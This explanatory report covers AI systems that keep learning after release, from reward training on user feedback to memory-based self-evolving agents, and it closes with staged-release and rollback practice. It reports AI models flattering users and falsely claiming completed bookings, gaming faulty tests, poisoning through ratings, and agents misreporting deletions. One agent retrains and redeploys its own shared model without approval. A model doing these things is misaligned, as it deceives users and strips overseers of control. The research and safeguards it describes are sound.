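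The second fault was that the model could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead, since part of the reward depended on its edits. This was harder to fix because a good assistant should ask when a request is unclear, and a simple penalty for questions would have discouraged that too. Because of a flaw in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited anything. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward function to stabilize it.

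### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but they argue that doing so is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, which alerts developers to the problem. The researchers add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

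That condition decides the matter, and the two cases differ on it:

| | GPT-4o | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Flattery and uncritical agreement | Broken tool calls and needless questions |
| What the user gets | A pleasant answer | A delay or no working code |
| Likely effect on users' reactions | More approval | More complaints |
| How the company found it | Users' complaints after full release | Monitoring of the share of edits, for the questions |
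| Remedy | Return to an earlier version | Correct the reward and keep training |

Cursor's argument works for faults that users notice and dislike, since a programmer who asked for a change and got none will soon complain. It fails for faults that users enjoy, such as flattery, because the company will take each thumbs-up as a sign that the model is behaving well.

Even Cursor's examples offer only partial support. Users' annoyance can correct a fault only if the reward takes it into account. Staff caught the needless questions by monitoring the model's behavior, and the model received no penalty for broken tool calls because the company left those examples out of training.

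The GPT-4o case is also less one-sided than the table suggests, because users exposed the flattery within about two days by posting absurd examples in public. One user had asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. People can enjoy one flattering answer and still object when they see the pattern. But the March version was also flattering and stayed in use for longer, so public ridicule probably works only for conspicuous faults.

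Users can't object to faults they don't see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users saw only the model's messages and tended to give poor ratings when it admitted the error. Over several rounds of training, the model learned to falsely claim that it had booked the ticket, or to talk users out of the trip. Programmers face a similar risk, because an edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in the code and count as a success.

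A fault can also affect so few people that it hardly shows in the averages. In another experiment, 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, such as support for drug use. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, but behaved properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from this group.

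Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which made the problem harder to see. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were language models, so Williams and colleagues can't show how many real people would give such ratings.

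The alternative is to train on simulated users alone. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a system that learns to imitate users and is then frozen while an agent practices on it. No real person is exposed to the agent's mistakes, and developers can repeat the same test. But Cursor points out that a simulated user may accept things that a real one would not. A company could use simulation to look for faults that users would enjoy or fail to notice, and use live reactions to find faults that annoy them.

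### People who vote to mislead

Some users deliberately try to change a model. The best-known early example involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours Tay was posting offensive messages, which Microsoft blamed on a coordinated attack by some users.

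It is uncertain whether Tay learned hatred from the public, as people often claim. PCWorld noted that Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked. Many believed that users had told Tay to repeat phrases after them and that it then added those phrases to its vocabulary. A model can repeat a phrase on request without learning from it, so some of the worst posts may not have resulted from updates.

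More recent research shows that votes can change what a model presents as fact. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who, like any other user, can only write prompts and rate the answers. It found that a few hundred interactions could be enough for the attacker to make a model give everyone false information, including invented financial news, and write less secure code.

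To find the upper limit of the effect, they also put false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user could not do. When 200 of the 2,000 training examples were false, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

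The models in these experiments were small, and a large provider would have far more honest ratings to offset the false ones. Hillel and colleagues reply that other research found the effect of poisoned examples depends more on their number than on their share of the data. If that holds for ratings, a large user base offers less protection than one would expect. *AI Integrity* (2026) also warns that attackers could use ratings to shift a model gradually without breaking into the company's systems.

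In a crisis, the same thing could happen without an attacker. If thousands of people believe in a false cure, they may approve of answers that recommend it and reject those that do not. If the model is updated every five hours, their votes could affect what other users read the same day.

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) proposes a defense that checks each proposed update against a record of the model's own safe behavior and penalizes only the updates that would weaken that behavior. This could protect established rules, such as refusing dangerous requests. But a record made before a pandemic can't contain the right answers about the new disease. For factual claims, a company would do better to ignore users' votes, rely on checked sources, and limit how much any one account can contribute.

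### Live training later in 2026

Other developers are trying to get more information from each interaction than a thumbs-up provides. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains agents while people use them, drawing on users' replies and corrections and the results of the agents' actions. It extracts from each one how well the last step went and what the agent should have done instead. A message such as "you changed the wrong file" is much more useful for training than a low rating, and an agent will find it harder to get a good rating through flattery if a program also checks the file.

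*Sleep-Time Training* (November 2026) notes that personal assistants are usually not updated after release, and proposes updating them between a user's sessions. The day's attempts are noisy and rarely succeed, so ordinary reward training has almost nothing to learn from. Another model therefore reconstructs how each task could have succeeded, and the software environment verifies the result before the assistant trains on it. This makes the reward depend less on whether the user was pleased.

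Cursor also still trains on synthetic tasks. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, it used 25 times as many as for Composer 2.

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, a paper from June 2026, makes the general case for live training. It argues that systems in use already receive feedback, and that a company that largely ignores this feedback gives up possible improvements indefinitely. The argument is strongest where the feedback measures the result itself, such as whether a program runs. It is weaker for advice, where the user's approval may be the only thing to measure. An assistant trained for one person would limit the reach of an attack, but no other users' ratings would offset that person's mistaken beliefs.

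## Agents that change through stored experience

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a code editor, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Cursor changes its agent by training the weights on users' reactions. Many other agents change without any update to their weights, by writing down what they learned from one task and reading it during later ones.

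### How a stored lesson changes a frozen model

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the cycle:

1. The agent attempts a task, such as finding an old order on a shopping website, and gets feedback on the result.
2. A language model condenses the attempt into a short lesson.
3. The software adds the lesson to a memory outside the model.
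4. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the most relevant lessons and gives them to the model along with the request.

The agent's action is y = π([x; M(x)]), where x is the new task, M(x) is the set of retrieved lessons and π is the frozen model. Because the memory M changes, the same request can lead to a different action a month later.

A self-evolving agent changes its own memory, tools, instructions or weights based on experience. Some write small programs for one task and keep them as tools. Others rewrite their standing instructions or the code that runs them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which one agent does the tasks while a second edits both agents, including its own editing procedure. The difficulty is then making sure the system keeps improving and does not degenerate.

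Agents can also change their weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built a model that writes its own training examples from new information and then trains on them. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that runs practice tasks between periods of work, then either edits its weights or leaves them alone. Its only outside signal is whether it completed each task.

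*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term only for agents whose updates improve their later work. A definition that doesn't require improvement is more useful for judging risk, because an agent can get better at its tasks and worse in other ways.

### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues tested whether lessons from harmless tasks could make an agent more willing to carry out harmful ones. Their agents first did ordinary tasks on test websites or in a simulated household and stored what they learned. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests, along with three stored lessons at each step. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each agent carried out without and with stored lessons.

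| Model | Browser test | Second web test | Household test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
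| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

Compliance rose in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 12 percentage points on the browser test, 3 on the second web test and 8 on the household test. Some of the individual changes are small. Claude's rise on the browser test amounts to about six more requests if the test had 100, as the whole-number percentages suggest, and could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for a rise in every comparison. Even if each model counts only once, all seven would rise by chance about once in 128 times.

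These agents used a memory that the researchers had built in advance. When the memory kept growing during use, compliance rose quickly and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level.

A longer prompt can by itself make a language model less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control on five of the models. They replaced the lessons with the same amount of descriptive text, added to the agent's standing instructions. On the browser test, average compliance was 41% without lessons, 53% with them and 43% with the added text. On the household test, it was 23%, 30% and 23%. Prompt length was therefore not the main cause of the increase. The control can't fully separate the effect of the lessons' content from that of their position, because the added text went into a different part of the prompt.

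### Why stored successes weaken refusals

To find the cause, the researchers read the cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, a lesson described an action that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in others, such as lighting something in a kitchen. In others, the lesson gave a general procedure, such as opening a container and putting an object inside, which the agent then applied to a harmful request. A memory of completed tasks contains only examples of how to proceed, so the agent has no examples of when to stop. Retrieving more lessons at a time made GPT-4o's behavior worse, even though each lesson was harmless.

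In a third kind of case, the lesson mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. These made up 18% to 39% of the cases in the household test, depending on the model. An agent that had failed at a harmful task because it garbled a command had not refused the task, so part of the measured decline in safety is a gain in competence.

Agents in real use also receive harmful requests and may store how they responded. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks and controlled what the agent stored about them. Storing only completed harmful tasks raised compliance further. Storing refusals, alone or alongside completed tasks, prevented much of the rise but made the agent too ready to refuse, so it completed fewer harmless tasks.

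Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 daily requests are harmful. Lowering its compliance with those requests from 50% to 37% prevents about one harmful act a day. If the same change makes it refuse 5% of the harmless requests, it also blocks about 50 of them a day. That trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that can transfer money but not for one that books meeting rooms.

Newer models have replaced all seven of these, so the percentages are not estimates for the agents in use at the end of 2026. The imbalance in the memory would be the same with any model, although a better model may be less easily swayed by it. Storing lessons can also change an agent so much that the safety evaluation it passed before release no longer applies. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this problem.

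### Misevolution in memory, tools and training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define "misevolution" as an agent's self-improvement that leads to unwanted or harmful results, even when nobody is attacking the agent. They looked for it in several parts of an agent.

A coding agent built on a large Qwen3 model worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and stored the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For roughly another quarter of requests, it neither refused nor produced working code, and a more capable agent might have succeeded.

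Stored experience can also teach an agent a bad shortcut. Shao and colleagues describe a customer service agent whose memory links refunds with high ratings, so it offers refunds to people who haven't asked for them. Training on users' reactions can cause the same problem, but here the agent has had no further training. In 40 test cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed such shortcuts against the interests of the user or the business more than 60% of the time. Because the researchers wrote the stored histories themselves, the figure measures how easily misleading memories sway a model, not how often such memories arise.

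**Tools.** Agents that wrote their own tools created and reused ones with potential security flaws in over 76% of cases. When agents looked for tools on the internet, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. A tool that is safe for one task can also be dangerous when reused for another. For example, an agent might write a program that publishes files at a public web address to share a concert poster, then use it on patient records.

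Shao and colleagues also tested models that generated their own coding problems and trained on them. Safety declined in every model, and it fell gradually in the two they followed over 200 training steps. Another agent, which had trained itself to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, since practice at completing tasks does little to preserve a model's ability to refuse.

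### When the tasks change

Events that change the right answer to a familiar question are hard for an agent with a memory, because its stored lessons predate the change. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on Gemini 3.6 Flash on sequences of tasks that changed every 50 tasks. They did not tell the agents when a change had occurred.

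The study compared three methods. ReasoningBank retrieves the stored lesson most similar to the new task. GEPA rewrites a section of the agent's standing instructions. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the memory files and the control code, and keeps an edit only if it improves results on the current kind of task.

One sequence had two kinds of task that used the same tools. In the first kind, users left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the second, users supplied everything and the agent lost points for needless questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an agent that had learned nothing.

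| Method | First task, just after learning it | First task, after learning the second | Second task, after learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +12.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| GEPA | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +9.5 | +11.5 | −2.0 |

GEPA learned the first task best but then lost most of its gains, because its new instructions displaced the old ones. ReasoningBank kept its old lessons but did not always apply the right ones, since similar requests now required opposite behavior. Meta-Harness maintained its performance on the first task but did slightly worse than an untrained agent on the second.

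Across all four sequences, the methods ended 1.4 to 3.7 points ahead of an agent that had learned nothing, so learning usually helped a little. Most of these scores come from 50 test tasks, each tried eight times, so differences of a point or two mean little. When only the subject matter changed, from one database to another, no method gained more than 0.3 points overall.

The confusion over similar requests is the result most relevant to a crisis. "Can I visit my father in hospital?" is worded the same before and during a lockdown, so a search by similarity will find the old answer. Storing the date and conditions with each lesson would let the software search by those as well.

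Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested whether agents revise an outdated rule. Their agents traded in simulated markets, with three rounds of experience under one pattern and then two after it changed. None of the nine methods they tried was reliably better at adapting than an agent that stored nothing. Two rounds give an agent very little evidence to learn from, as do the first weeks of a pandemic.

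The averages in this study also hid some severe losses. With one method, performance on an earlier kind of task fell in 20.8% of runs, slightly less often than for the agent that stored nothing (23.6%), but when it fell, the loss was nearly twice as large as for that agent. A company that runs thousands of separate agents should therefore check the worst of them as well as the average.

### Checks before a lesson is saved

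One safeguard is to test each proposed update and save it only if it passes. Lin and colleagues compared an agent that saved updates freely with one that saved an update only if it improved results without making earlier results worse.

| | No checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed improvements | 0% | 16.5% |
| Saved updates that improved results | 9.3% | 29.5% |

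"Harmful" here means that an update lowered the agent's scores on unseen trading tasks, not that it led to unsafe acts. The checks halved harmful updates, but about seven in ten of the updates saved with checks still brought no improvement. The test results used to decide whether to save an update agreed with results on unseen tasks only 56% of the time, about the same as without checks. Lin and colleagues conclude that the checks made the agents more stable mainly by letting fewer updates through.

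If both error rates are measured over the same decisions, the checks are worthwhile when a harmful update does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a missed improvement. That is probably true of an agent that handles prescriptions, but it may not be in the first days of an emergency, when an agent that rejects a needed correction keeps giving the old answer. A safety check would also need different tests, including harmful requests, because in Zhao's experiments even lessons from harmless tasks made agents more likely to comply with harmful requests.

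### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams often share a record of what each has done, so one agent's experience becomes part of another's instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads this way in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by writing code tailored to it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

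| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat submitted to an AI reviewer, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

The figures come from different experiments, so only the large differences between them are informative. The reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, but a third of the agents that saw the cheats went on to cheat. They could see from the label "rejected" that the method was not allowed, but they could still learn how to do it from the code. Removing a rejected cheat from the shared record would be safer than leaving it there with a warning label, though Vaid did not test this.

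Some agents also started cheating without an example. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a comparison group that had an empty team record and instructions without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

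Whether the habit lasted depended on what the agent carried forward. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%. Short notes may therefore filter out some bad habits, but they are not a dependable barrier because models can also write bad instructions into them. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI found unauthorized instructions in summaries that some of its models wrote during training for their own later use.

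Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbors' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well once the record had labeled a cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning. But the cheating in the networks did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

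All of these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show that cheating can spread quickly once it appears, but not how often it appears in real teams of agents.

### An agent that retrained its own model

An agent can also change the weights it runs on, if it has access to them. In September 2026 the AI security firm Irregular described such a case in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. The researchers used the same open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download, to power both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The application was meant to translate plain requests into an invented query language, but it got every test query wrong.

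The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the application handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent traced the problem to the shared model, trained it on new examples and deployed the new version, which then powered the application and every later copy of the agent.

Irregular found that more capable models were more likely to choose this repair, as were agents with access to the weights and training tools. Agents were less likely to choose it when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. They also proposed retraining more reliably than they completed it.

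Retraining made some sense, because the model had never seen the invented language and training is a normal way to teach it one. But it was dangerous because the change reached far beyond the application. In further experiments, a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later repeat it without access to the original source. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned. The agent may have had permission for each step, but nobody had approved replacing the model for everyone who used it. A company can prevent this by denying maintenance agents write access to the weights, or by requiring a person to approve any replacement.

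### How continual learning could help alignment

Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Learning during use could improve alignment as well as erode it. Developers can't foresee every situation, but an agent that remembers a correction can avoid repeating the mistake, and a steady supply of corrections would help developers find failures in their training sooner. Some of the results above support this. Stored refusals limited the rise in harmful compliance, and honest warnings sharply reduced cheating among agents that had not seen a cheat accepted.

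Stored text also has advantages over new weights in an emergency. If a hospital stops all visits, its staff can add one note to an assistant's memory, and it will apply from the next question. They can read the note, correct it and give it an expiry date. Retraining the model would take longer and might change other answers.

Memory could also make agents easier to supervise, since people can read what an agent has stored and compare its account of past work with the record. Reading the memory works best for catching lessons that are wrong or dangerous in themselves. The lessons Zhao's agents drew from harmless tasks each looked harmless, so people also need to test what the agent does.

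So far, the case for these benefits rests more on argument than on long trials. It is strongest when people decide what an agent stores about safety, and weaker when the agent chooses its own lessons based on whether a task succeeded.

### Deleting a memory and undoing a change in weights

When a stored lesson causes trouble, the simplest remedy is to delete it, which leaves the rest of the memory intact. The lesson was never in the model's weights, so its direct influence ends as soon as the software can no longer retrieve it.

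A change in weights cannot be undone this selectively, because the same weights support many abilities. A developer who kept a copy of the earlier weights can restore them exactly, but the model then loses whatever it has learned since. Without a copy, the developer can only try to correct the fault by training the model again, which may introduce new faults.

| | Stored memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|
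| Can people read the change? | Yes, though its effect may be hard to predict | No, they have to test the model |
| Can they remove one lesson? | Yes, if they find every copy | Not reliably |
| Can they restore an earlier state? | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes, from a saved copy |
| What may remain afterwards? | Lessons, tools and other agents' notes based on it | Memories and data that the changed model produced |

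The last row shows the main weakness of deletion. Suppose an agent stores one lesson per task, retrieves a bad lesson in 2% of its tasks, and handles 500 tasks before anyone notices. It will have written about ten lessons after reading the bad one, and deleting the original leaves those ten in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair such later lessons, or on whether a fault returns once the agent starts learning again. A developer can make the affected lessons traceable by recording, with each new lesson, which earlier ones the agent had read.

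An agent's report that it has deleted something is not enough to confirm the deletion. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. Someone should search the storage directly and then repeat the task that first exposed the problem. If the agent has also trained on the lesson, deleting the stored text will not remove the lesson from the weights, and the developer will need a copy of the model from before that training.

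## Releasing, watching and reversing updates

A developer can restore an earlier model only if someone saved it and everything else it needs to run. Companies that run large online services worked out how to do this long before they had chatbots, through a discipline called site reliability engineering, which began at Google. Hilton (2017) explains in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google's engineers treat any new release as possibly faulty because some faults appear only in live use. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, new versions of programs and settings trigger most of the company's incidents.

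The original handbook, Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, dates from 2016, and Google has since rewritten it completely, partly to cover AI. *AI in SRE*, a 2026 white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, still calls the handbook's core methods the industry standard.

### Before users see the update

The first step is to save everything that shapes the system's behavior under one version number: training data, code, weights, standing instructions, stored memory and alert thresholds. The team needs the weights as well as the data and code because training twice on the same data often produces two different models, as Breck, Cai and colleagues note in *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist of 28 tests drawn from Google's experience. An agent's memory changes with every task, so the team needs a copy of it from each release and a log of what the agent has added since.

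A version should include the model's instructions, because a single line can change behavior. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. One was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic found the problem only when it later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

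The second step is to run the update against fixed test suites to check whether the system has kept its old abilities. Breck and colleagues recommend setting limits for each important group of cases as well as for the total. The suites should include past crises, harmful requests and every serious failure the team has already found. Google tests its AI operations agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents, which shows whether they can handle current conditions.

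Next, the team runs the update in shadow, on copies of live requests, while users see only the old version's answers. This works well for a hospital risk score. It is less informative for a chatbot, because the user's next message responds to the old version's answer, so the test doesn't show how a conversation with the new version would develop. The team must also block a shadow agent from taking real actions, or a customer might receive the same refund twice.

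### From a few users to everyone

In a canary release, a small share of users receives the update and everyone else serves as the control group. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. The team could miss that 1% among ordinary errors, so it has to chart the two groups separately.

The two groups also have to be compared over the same period. Google warns against switching everyone to the new model and comparing results before and after, because conditions change from day to day for reasons unrelated to the update. For example, a hospital that moved all its patients to a new model in mid-March 2020 could not have separated the effect of the update from that of Covid-19.

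If the canary does well, the team expands the release in stages, perhaps to 5%, 25% and then 100% of users. Google suggests looking for obvious faults, such as crashes, in the first stage and using subtler measures once more users have the update. Each stage should last long enough for a fault to show. For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one job takes. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts death within 28 days needs a canary that runs for more than 28 days.

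The team should write down in advance which results will stop the release, and have software stop it automatically when they occur. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that compares key measures during a release, after which the release can continue, be rolled back or trigger an alert to a person. Each extra measure adds to the chance of a false alarm. Google suggests using a dozen at most, and warns that operators may ignore or disable a check that gives too many false alarms.

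Rollback should restore the whole saved version because an old model may, for example, be unable to read memory in a newer format. The team should discover this before an emergency, so Breck and colleagues advise practicing rollback in normal conditions.

The last step is a blameless review, in which the team works out how a fault got through its process. The team doesn't punish whoever made the change, because people who fear punishment tend to leave out details that the team needs.

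There is little evidence of how much these steps help. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. That is a large benefit for one step, but it leaves the rest to other safeguards. The steps also take work. When Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen teams at Google, no test on their list was used by more than 80% of the teams. One team without suitable tools had tried one canary release and found it so painful that it vowed never to do another.

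### Service-level objectives and error budgets

A service-level objective is a target for how well a service should work over a given period, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully over 30 days. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows, here 0.1%. For a service that is either up or down, this is about 43 minutes of downtime a month, according to a Google engineer in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives (Google)*. A target of 100% would be extremely expensive and would leave no room for releases.

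The error budget can be used to measure how much harm a faulty release does. In an example from Google Cloud, a service with a 0.1% budget normally uses half of it on background errors. The other half equals about 21.6 minutes of complete failure a month. An update that fails 20% of requests uses 12 of those minutes if it goes to everyone for an hour, but only 0.6 if it goes to a 5% canary for the same hour.

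In the same example, the reliability team blocks further releases if the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on new features as a last resort, and Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, stresses that the policy is not a punishment.

The rule is based on the assumption that releases cause most of the failures, so stopping them will help. But a pandemic can use up the error budget of a model that nobody has changed, and a freeze would then block the update that might repair it. The policy should exempt updates that address the cause of the errors, though these still need a canary release because a rushed repair can make things worse.

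### How many conversations a canary needs

Website failures are common enough to show up quickly in a canary, but harmful answers from a chatbot may be rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a chatbot behaves harmfully in 0.1% of conversations and an update doubles this to 0.2%. The number of conversations needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

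Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the test's power), so the test would miss one such doubling in five. Each group needs about 23,500 conversations, of which about 24 would be harmful with the old version and 47 with the new one.

| Hypothetical change in the harmful rate | Conversations in each group |
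|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.6 million |

If the chatbot has 200,000 conversations a day and 5% go to the canary, the canary takes over two days to reach 23,500 conversations. Using the other 95% as the control group shortens this to about a day and a half. In five hours, the canary would handle only about 2,100 conversations. In that many, the old version would be expected to produce two harmful ones and the new version four.

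These figures also assume that someone can correctly identify every harmful conversation. If an automatic grader instead catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the flagged share rises only from 1.09% to 1.18%, and the test needs about 222,000 conversations in each group. Human reviewers could remove most of the false alarms by checking the flagged conversations, but they would have to read hundreds of conversations for each release.

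### Small losses that add up

A model can also get worse through updates that each pass their tests. Suppose a company allows an update to score up to 0.5 points below the version it replaces, and releases one every five hours, the interval Jackson and colleagues describe for Composer. It would release about 34 updates in a week, so the score could fall by about 17 points without any update failing.

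That is the most the rule permits, and most real sequences of updates would lose less. If each update moved the score up or down at random by half a point, the typical change after a week would be about 3 points. But the company would not notice even a steady decline by checking updates one at a time. On a test of 1,000 questions, the score of a model that gets 90% right has a standard error of about 0.9 points, larger than the loss the company is trying to limit.

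The remedy is to also compare every update with a reference version, a fixed version that the team has tested fully. If the company allows a total loss of 2 points against the reference, the fifth update in a steady decline fails, about a day after the decline began. Breck and colleagues similarly recommend a tight limit against the previous version to catch sudden drops, and looser fixed limits to catch slow declines over many versions.

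The reference helps only if it stays fixed. If the company replaced it every week with the latest version and allowed another 2-point loss each time, the model could lose 104 points in a year without breaking the rule. A new reference should have to pass the full set of tests, and the team should keep the original for comparison.

A change in the world can also make some answers in the test's answer key wrong. A hospital assistant that correctly learned about a ban on visits would lose points on a question about visiting hours. The team should score such questions separately from those whose answers should never change, such as how to respond to a request for a dangerous drug dose.

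### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that new versions of the program, including its machine learning models, went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company used a faster route, without stages, for files that tell the program which patterns of behavior to look for.

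CrowdStrike sent out such a file at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the resulting crashes to a mismatch between the 21 input fields defined for this type of file and the 20 values the program supplied. Earlier tests and four earlier updates had worked because they used a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. The new file required a specific value in that field, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it assumed that there would be 21 values.

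CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the file but did not repair the crashed ones, which people at first had to fix by hand. About 99% of the usual number of machines were back online by July 29. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to only 1% of the eight million devices and stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed.

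The fault was in ordinary code, not in the learned models. But the tests missed it for a reason familiar from machine learning: neither they nor four earlier successful updates had included the condition that caused the crashes. CrowdStrike's review lists six weaknesses, from a missing check on the number of fields to the lack of staged release. Fixing almost any one of them would have prevented the crashes or limited their number. The company has since begun releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

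### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a file that lists its inputs, or features. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network because attackers change their methods quickly.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that on November 18 a change to database permissions made the query that generates this file return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the traffic-routing software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet outages, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected services.

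| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic starts to fail |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | A workaround reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Staff focus on restoring an earlier file |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation of new files |
| 14:30 | Most traffic flows again after they send out a good file |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

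Cloudflare detected the problem in three minutes but took about two hours to find the cause. It was changing the database gradually, so at first only some of its machines produced faulty files. But each new file took effect suddenly across the whole network, so the network failed and recovered as good and bad files alternated. This looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's status page also happened to go down at the time.

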